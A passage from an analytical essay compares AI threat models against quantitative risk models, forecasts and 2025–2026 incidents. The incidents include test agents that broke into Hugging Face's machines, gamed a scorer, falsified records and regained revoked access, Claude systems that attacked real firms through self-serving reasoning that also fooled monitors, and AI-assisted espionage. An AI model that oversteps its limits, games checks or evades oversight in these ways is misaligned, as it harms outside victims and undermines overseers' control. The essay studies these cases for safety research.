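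*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) finds that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors each combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees, because training doesn't give them a blueprint of how the system works. An AI regulator who relied on estimated probabilities would therefore depend on them more than an aviation regulator does, even though the estimates for AI are much worse.

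### Six steps from a scenario to yearly damage

The AI safety organisation SaferAI has worked out a method for producing such estimates, which it describes in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In the cyber example this gives 560 combinations. They drop the unrealistic ones and keep those that are common, or that AI is likely to change.
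2. They break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the steps of an attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. They estimate all of these for a world without AI, using historical records and incident reports, and an expert reviews the result. To test one reviewer, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three.
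4. They choose indicators of what an AI system can do. So far these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A suitable benchmark is relevant to the scenario, widely accepted, and still too hard for the best AI systems to complete.
5. They ask experts how each level of ability would change the estimates. For example, if a certain coding task is the hardest that an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with that system to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware? Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and can revise them.
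6. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the year's damage, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a range of possible damages with a probability for each part of it.

The calculation inside the sixth step is simple:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If an attack needs every step to work, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. If an attacker can try two independent ways into a network, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

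The figures in this table are invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting in | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of running the malware | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of locking the files | 20% | 25% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3.75% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
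| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $67.5 million |

None of the estimated factors rises by more than a quarter, yet the damage more than triples. A test of a single capability could easily miss this increase in damage.

The method also makes it clearer what would count against a model. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold, and consistent yearly statistics show no effect, that is significant evidence against it. As with Carlsmith's premises, two experts can compare their estimates for each factor to see where they disagree. The main drawback is that one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question, and there aren't many of them.

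### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

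For the other eight scenarios, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible figures.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. It had the largest effect on amateur phishing, where the simulated experts mentioned personalised emails and research on victims. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Given what Astra could do a year later, those higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

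In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think the reduction is partly an artefact. Some estimates without AI had a long tail of very high values, which pulled up the average. The simulated experts gave narrower and more even ranges, so the average fell.

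Human and simulated experts both supplied estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the total depended heavily on whose figures were used. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Errors in these quantities multiply, so if all three in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be only 2.7% of what it should be. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

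The human experts' figures aren't a reliable standard either. One expert gave an estimate for a world with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. Both groups could also be far from the truth, since nobody has data linking benchmark scores to real attacks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help people decide which risks to work on first. That fits the distinction between ranking risks and setting limits, though it may still overstate how useful the models are. If the way an estimator draws a range can make AI seem to reduce a risk, a ranking of the nine scenarios is unreliable too. Comparisons within the one scenario that people estimated look more trustworthy.

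It isn't clear whether the totals are too high or too low. None of the nine scenarios involves a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models the risk of attackers using AI to build worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, and notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber skills might cause harm. Missing scenarios and poorly modelled extreme losses bias the totals downward. But Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, and they don't model how defenders would respond, both of which bias the totals upward.

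### A network built around a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision that a threat model has to support, which is whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a level at which somebody should act, for instance by pausing a release or ordering an audit.

Their tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. The diagram also includes defences, so a better spam filter lowers the chance that a phishing attack works. When analysts get new evidence about one part of the network, they can update their estimates for the parts connected to it.

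SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network for its final calculation, but a much simpler one that mostly multiplies the probabilities of the steps. An invented example shows why the connections matter. If half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average chance of success at each step is 50%. Multiplying these averages gives a two-step attack a 25% chance, but the true figure is 41%, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly skilled. With ten steps, multiplication gives 0.1%, while the true figure is 17%.

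Murray and colleagues try to avoid this error by asking experts for the chance that the attacker passes each step, given that they passed the previous one. In the two-step example, the right answer for the second step is then 82%. This works if the experts can make the adjustment in their heads. The method also misses some connections outside the attack. More people will probably attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed, but the models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success.

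A fuller network can include such connections, but it needs many more probabilities. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these from little data. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, which makes it a poor way to show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. Neither method solves the validation problem, but SaferAI's seems better for finding the weak step in a particular attack, and Jackson and colleagues' for deciding whether defences are keeping a threat below an agreed level.

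### Forecasting records

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and many have underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced results at that level in July 2025. This is a good reason to be wary when forecasters with excellent records in other fields say an AI capability is a decade away.

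Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and may lose control of the resulting systems. In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a development that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three.

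Authors who grade their own work have some freedom in how they combine measures and how strictly they read vague predictions. Still, these authors could grade their work only because they had published specific, dated predictions, which few other proponents of AI threat models have done.

Even if every graded prediction in *AI 2027* had been correct, that would have supported only part of its threat model. Predictions about benchmarks and spending test what Shah calls the development model. The harm pathway also requires that AI systems acquire aims nobody intended and hide them, and that the company carries on despite warnings, and correct benchmark predictions are hardly evidence for either.

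Suppose two people both give a capability a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. One thinks it would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time, and the other 0.1% of the time, so their overall estimates of catastrophe from it are 4% and 0.04%. If the capability arrives by 2030, those estimates rise to 10% and 0.1%. Both people were equally right about the capability, but their estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of 100. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed in much the same way.

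Forecasters can build a track record on the harm pathway only by making predictions about it, such as how often AI systems will evade their operators' instructions in ordinary use, or how many criminal groups will change their methods because of AI.

### When prevention works

A sound threat model can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a threat model predicts eight serious AI-assisted attacks next year, companies respond with better filters and closer monitoring, and only one attack happens. That number is consistent both with a critic's claim that the prediction was alarmist and with a defender's claim that the safeguards worked.

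The companies' records might help settle the matter. If their filters stopped seven serious attempts, the holder has a good case. If they stopped none, the prediction was probably wrong, although some attackers may have given up without trying. Open-weight systems offer another comparison, because users can remove their safeguards. If equally capable open-weight systems were available all year and nobody used them for a serious attack, the case that the filters prevented attacks is weaker.

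It also helps to make two forecasts, one with the safeguards and one without, as the experts in the Delphi study did. Someone who holds the threat model might have predicted eight attacks without the filters and one with them. That makes the prediction fair to test, but a critic who expected one attack either way would have done just as well. To distinguish the two views, researchers would need evidence about what the filters prevented. They could get some by giving testers the same AI system without its safeguards, in a closed environment, and seeing whether the testers could complete the attacks.

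## How the models fared against incidents and trials

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems broke into several real organisations. Spies carried out one of these attacks, and the others happened while the AI systems were taking a test. None was close to catastrophic, so they are evidence only about the early steps towards a catastrophe. A laboratory trial and some employment figures are relevant to threat models for which the break-ins provide little evidence.

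### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI system that customers could already use, and of a research system that it never intended to release. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of one of the systems working on its own task, and switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the systems' full ability. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

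Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and no AI system has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. There were about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI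 connected its agents to the attack.

The agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's automated scorer would have accepted it. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer also checked how an agent had obtained its flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool this nonexistent check, and Hugging Face seemed a promising place to look for clues.

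The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives in the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to pick a main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the motives overlap, since another agent's records might reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked. The difference still matters because a way to fool the scorer helps with every task, not only the one that a stolen solution answers.

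The transcripts don't support Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that this rarely stopped them. One agent's reasoning ended with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

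### What the loss-of-control researchers got right

Cotra's account of training, published four years earlier, describes an AI system that seeks reward and gets it by taking control of the process that provides it. The agents' projects closely resemble this, since they tried to swap the programs they were attacking for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and tamper with the scoring. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records, though all the cases they found were small experiments.

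OpenAI also found that this behaviour began in training. It was specification gaming, as in the boat race, but it had real victims. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research system, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

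Other parts of the loss-of-control argument fit the agents' behavior less well. The agents showed no sign of pursuing any goal beyond passing the test. They worked hard to deceive the scorer but made very little effort to deceive people, and they described their plans openly in their reasoning. The DeepMind team expected AI systems to deceive their overseers deliberately, while the critic of its consensus threat model thought training could reward misleading outputs without any AI system plotting a takeover. The agents' behavior fits the critic's view rather better.

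The agents helped one another more than most people would have predicted, whereas the AI system in the paperclip story works alone. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. This readiness to cooperate is a problem for anyone who plans to use AI to monitor AI. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two systems that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they say they can't rule them out.

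Fortune notes that their inquiry was also narrow, because OpenAI asked for an analysis of only the days around the attack. Wijk and colleagues therefore didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants such investigations to answer both questions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has given its own answer to the second, using training data that outsiders can't check. No one knows how far the attack would have gone, because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

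The incident fits poorly with the companies' own threat models. OpenAI was right that hacking skill had become dangerous, but its thresholds describe how that skill would help an attacker, and in this case there was no attacker. In its report, OpenAI now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction.

### Anthropic's four incidents

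OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

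In all four incidents, Claude was working alone on a hacking exercise with a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional one, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security firm's database. An internal research system broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth and doesn't think it was more severe than the others.

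Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the target was real. The system acknowledged possible harm more often, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the system interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

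Biased reasoning falls between an honest mistake and the deliberate deception that the DeepMind team expected, but it can defeat oversight in much the same way as deception. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The system had reasoned that nothing real was at stake, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

How alarming the incidents look depends on the figure used. The first three involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The first figure mostly reflects how rarely a faulty connection and a tempting target occurred together, while the second reflects how the system behaves when they do. Two newer systems, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time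 in such tests. Before doing so, they always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so 30% may overstate how often they would misbehave against a real company.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* summarised Anthropic's position as being that the sabotage risk from two earlier systems, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was "very low but not negligible". That claim was about actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and the four incidents don't contradict it. But they weaken the kind of evidence behind such claims, because Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

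### The UK institute's runs

OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant to keep their AI systems offline. A case the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, involving 122 runs, is a useful comparison because the institute allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 this access, again without cyber safeguards, and that the system took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

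Mythos 5 had legitimate access and still went beyond what it was allowed to do, so a leaky test environment can't explain its behavior. Someone who expects loss of control can fairly cite the case, but how much weight it deserves depends on how clearly the instructions set the limits. In Anthropic's own incidents, no prompt specified which systems Claude could attack, so whoever wrote the exercise is partly to blame. OpenAI's test, by contrast, told agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it. The break-in at Hugging Face is therefore the stronger evidence on this point.

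### Rival explanations of the break-ins

These incidents were not an early loss of control in the strict sense, since OpenAI stopped the tests and began removing the agents' access within hours of understanding what was happening. But the EU's Code refers to losing the ability to "reliably" direct or shut down a system, and for more than a week OpenAI couldn't direct agents whose activities it didn't know about. The agents had also made themselves harder to remove. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created, and on 19 July, agents running a different internal system found keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. "Deviation", the mildest of the three degrees that Stix and colleagues distinguish, seems about right for the outcome, but the start of a worse case would also look like this, with agents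 leaving behind tools that later agents can use.

A more mundane explanation is that the companies failed to contain ordinary software properly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its AI systems were getting out of their test environments. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. Staff took the store offline and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. Anthropic also believes that its incidents wouldn't have occurred in a properly isolated environment.

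This explanation supports the remedies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as narrow permissions and monitoring, and so does a later experiment at OpenAI. When researchers ran the hacking test with the instructions and software from the company's commercial products, its AI systems' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That is impressive for an ordinary measure, although OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

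But poor containment explains only how the agents reached real victims. Most software does nothing with a gap in its isolation, but these agents searched for one and told each other where it was. OpenAI doesn't attribute the incident to containment alone either, and describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The incidents also exposed a gap in safety frameworks built around release. Companies remove safeguards during tests, so the systems had the fewest protections when their developers knew least about them. The system behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so requirements for release would have done little to restrain it. A company can accept this criticism whatever it thinks about misalignment. The fairly clear remedy is to treat testing a dangerous ability as a dangerous activity in itself.

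If poor isolation was the main problem, as the containment explanation holds, break-ins should become rare once companies fix it, even as AI systems improve. If training keeps rewarding systems for getting around obstacles, as the loss-of-control explanation holds, each fix will last only until a more capable system finds a new gap. This second prediction seems too strong for systems that companies also train against such behaviour. Anthropic's lower figures for its newer systems suggest that such training helps, although a rate of 30% in a simulation is still far too high to consider the problem solved.

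### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case much closer to what company frameworks had prepared for. A group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

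The incident supports the companies' belief that people will misuse AI systems for serious attacks. It doesn't show how much Claude helped, because a state's hackers could have attacked the same organisations without it, perhaps more slowly or with more staff. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic for most of this, since it was the company that could see the conversations.

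The campaign fits poorly with one result from the cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues, whose simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder highly skilled spies. In the campaign, skilled spies chose to give an AI system most of the work. They may have been wrong to do so, but their choice lends some support to the researchers' suspicion that the result was partly an artefact.

The espionage campaign is also modest evidence for the concern about concentrated power, because a state that can run such a campaign with a few human decisions needs fewer people who might refuse to take part or reveal it. But the targets were foreign organisations, and using fewer hackers abroad is very different from dominating one's own citizens.

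A more destructive version of the campaign would also be hard to classify under the oversight condition in California's SB 53, because lawyers could dispute whether half a dozen human decisions amount to "meaningful" oversight of a cyberattack.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on biological uplift comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience were assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI systems of the time. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

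AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most notably growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%). When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced novices' success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

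By that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both put extra biological safeguards on some of their AI systems because they couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. The trial suggests that the help was smaller than company frameworks had led people to expect, and smaller than good scores on written biology tests might imply. This is the gap between method and application that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since knowing the right answer is only part of doing the experiment.

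However, the trial was too small to be conclusive. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. A doubling would matter a great deal if many people were attempting an attack. The participants also used AI systems from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 systems. The result is good evidence against the claim that chatbots had already turned novices into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence about Claude Opus 5.5, or about the experts and well-funded teams that the companies' higher thresholds cover.

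### Firms and young workers

Testing the slower threat models requires evidence from the economy. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that the share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in just under five years. Large firms are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

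These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast well. AI systems that could break into dozens of production machines arrived in a year when most American firms weren't using AI. The figures don't show that adoption will stay slow, and they don't distinguish firms that use AI a lot from those that use it a little.

AI may affect young workers' employment first. In an August 2026 update of their study of American employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a large gap for a technology that most firms haven't adopted. AI may not be responsible for all of it, since employers also cut junior hiring for other reasons, such as high interest rates or earlier overhiring.

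Kulveit and colleagues would see the gap as an early sign that employers need people less, but their threat model depends on much larger changes, which could take years to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a difficult period for young programmers without expecting people in general to lose their influence. Both sides would have predicted roughly these figures, so the figures are little help in choosing between them.

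The evidence from these two years gives the least support to Kasirzadeh's model of accumulative risk. The model requires harm in one part of society to make other parts more fragile, and none of these cases seems to have spread that way.

In the table, "support" means that a case matched the expectations of a threat model's proponents better than those of their rivals. "Strain" means that the proponents have something to explain about the case, and "silence" means that the case hardly bears on the threat model.

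| Case | Misuse, as in company thresholds | Loss of control | Gradual or accumulative harm | Concentration of power | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Strain: no attacker and no release | Support for the early steps | Silence | Silence | Strain: harm before adoption |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Strain: no attacker | Weak support: reckless, but no hidden aims found | Silence | Silence | Weak strain: isolation would probably have prevented them |
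| UK institute's runs | Strain: no attacker | Weak support: depends on how clear the limits were | Silence | Silence | Weak strain: no faulty isolation to blame |
| Espionage campaign | Support | Silence | Silence | Weak support: AI did the work of a state's staff | Silence |
| Biology trial | Weak strain: no clear uplift, but a wide interval | Silence | Silence | Silence | Weak support: test scores overstated practical help |
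| Firms' adoption of AI | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Support |
| Young workers' employment | Silence | Silence | Weak support | Silence | Weak strain: a large gap at an early stage |

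## Whether to merge the models, choose one or keep several

The break-ins, the laboratory trial and the employment figures don't rule out any of the main threat models. People who have to act can try to combine the models into one, choose the most convincing or most alarming, or keep several and accept that they don't fit together neatly.

### Misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo made the boldest proposal for combining threat models in his October 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argues that the distinction between misuse and misalignment makes sense while AI systems are tools, but much less once they are agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to do something on its own, and from then on the case looks much like one in which the agent had the idea itself.

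The technical work overlaps too. A company that watches for criminal customers needs much of the same monitoring as one that watches for misbehaving AI systems. A system that behaves well until its aims suddenly change is about as hard to detect as one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger somebody planted. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people write to make a system break its rules, because both are outside inputs that make a system misbehave.

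Ngo therefore suggests talking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems, such as terrorist groups or law-breaking corporations, that try to grab power illegitimately. Nobody may know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge, but Ngo thinks engineers and governments usually don't need to find out. He pays more attention to a coalition's size. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI is too widely available, while people who fear large ones worry that control of it is too concentrated. He suspects that American Democrats lean towards the first worry and Republicans towards the second, and he wants a single frame that would keep the field from splitting along party lines.

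The proposal handles mixed cases well. An employee who secretly trains his company's AI system to serve him is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment, but if he is after power, he and the system are plainly a misaligned coalition. Ngo is probably also right about the first hours of an emergency, when the defenders will cut off access, save the records and warn the targets, whoever is behind the attack.

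After that, the right response depends on who is in charge. Suppose a company discovers that an employee and several copies of its AI system have been sending the trained model to an outside server. If the employee gave the orders, the company can fire him, call the police and probably go on using the system. If the system talked him into it, firing him removes only one accomplice. Thousands of copies with the same aim are still working for customers, so the company has to stop running all of them. The threat of prison might also have deterred the employee, and nobody knows of an equivalent for an AI system.

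In Ngo's own examples, the threat and the response to it depend heavily on the actor. The risk that terrorists will download an AI system is a reason to restrict open-weight releases. A state that builds bioweapons will have good AI systems anyway, so open releases might mostly help the people defending against it. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that runs throughout a major military. So his proposal removes one division but needs a new one between types of coalition, which he says he can't yet classify clearly.

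His definition also leaves some cases out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests they wanted power for its own sake. In gradual disempowerment, nobody has to seize power. People will also disagree about what counts as "illegitimate" in the cases where they most need an answer, such as when an elected government uses AI against its opponents under laws written before such AI existed.

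### One list of 1,725 risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) attempts a more modest merger, combining lists of risks but not the explanations behind them. The March 2026 version of the database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers built it partly because people use one word for several problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a chatbot leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens.

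The researchers sort each risk by type of harm, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. They also sort it by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is released.

The database makes a good checklist because no single document covers all 24 of its subdomains. The average document covers 8, and the most thorough covers 20. Only 13% of the risks listed arise before release, and only 7% of the documents discuss what can happen when many AI systems interact. The attack on Hugging Face involved both neglected categories, since many agents cooperated during a pre-release test. A safety team that worked through the whole list would at least have had a reason to consider that combination.

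A list of risks can't show which ones matter most. Slattery and colleagues counted risks listed in documents. Where they could identify a cause, they attributed 42% of the entries to AI systems and 38% to people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that many of these entries overlap. When several authors describe the same risk, the count rises even though the risk is no greater.

The database also doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Interaction is central to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, so the database can list every risk in her scenario without showing how they combine. DeepMind's consensus threat model did merge causes as well as risks, but it drew on accounts that already had a lot in common.

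### A middle ground with *AI 2027*

Another way to merge two threat models is to take a position between them. Narayanan and Kapoor say many people have tried this with "AI as Normal Technology" and the *AI 2027* scenario of automated AI research, but think it is surprisingly hard. Each side has a coherent account of how technology changes society, they argue, and combining parts of both may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

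Suppose one forecaster expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 because it will improve itself and overcome the practical obstacles. Another expects this by 2080 because those obstacles lie outside the AI and self-improvement can't remove them. Averaging the two dates gives 2055, which neither forecaster has given any reason to expect.

The two sides don't agree on what they disagree about. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats self-improving AI as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, since they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. When critics ask them what 2027 will look like, they say it will be pretty much like 2025. The critics then ask about 2035 or 2045, and see the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only within their critics' worldview.

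They conclude that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. But they also write in the same essay that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a person can coherently accept one set without the other. This is a reason to doubt their conclusion, because it allows at least one consistent middle position, in which AI spreads through the economy slowly but highly capable systems are hard to control. A developer could then have a dangerous system in its own data centre while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy one. The break-ins of 2026 look a bit like a mild version of this.

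The two sides have found common ground without merging their views. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. Both sides think that alignment is unsolved, that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, that today's AI systems shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced systems during training.

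Their long-term forecasts stayed far apart. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* authors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They accepted that if strong AGI were built and used within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

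Narayanan and Kapoor consider agreement on policy more important than agreement in beliefs, and the joint essay is a good argument for that. But agreement was easier because most of the eleven points are calls for openness and caution, which require little sacrifice under either view. The essay doesn't settle whether governments should restrict open-weight systems. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions, which make much more sense if superintelligence is close.

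### The case for choosing one

A researcher has to decide which AI system to study and which behaviour to look for, and a threat model helps her do that. A threat model that is wrong in many details may still be more useful than waiting another year for a better one. Planners are in a similar position, since a hospital that practises for a power failure on a winter night will learn something useful even if the real emergency is a flood in July.

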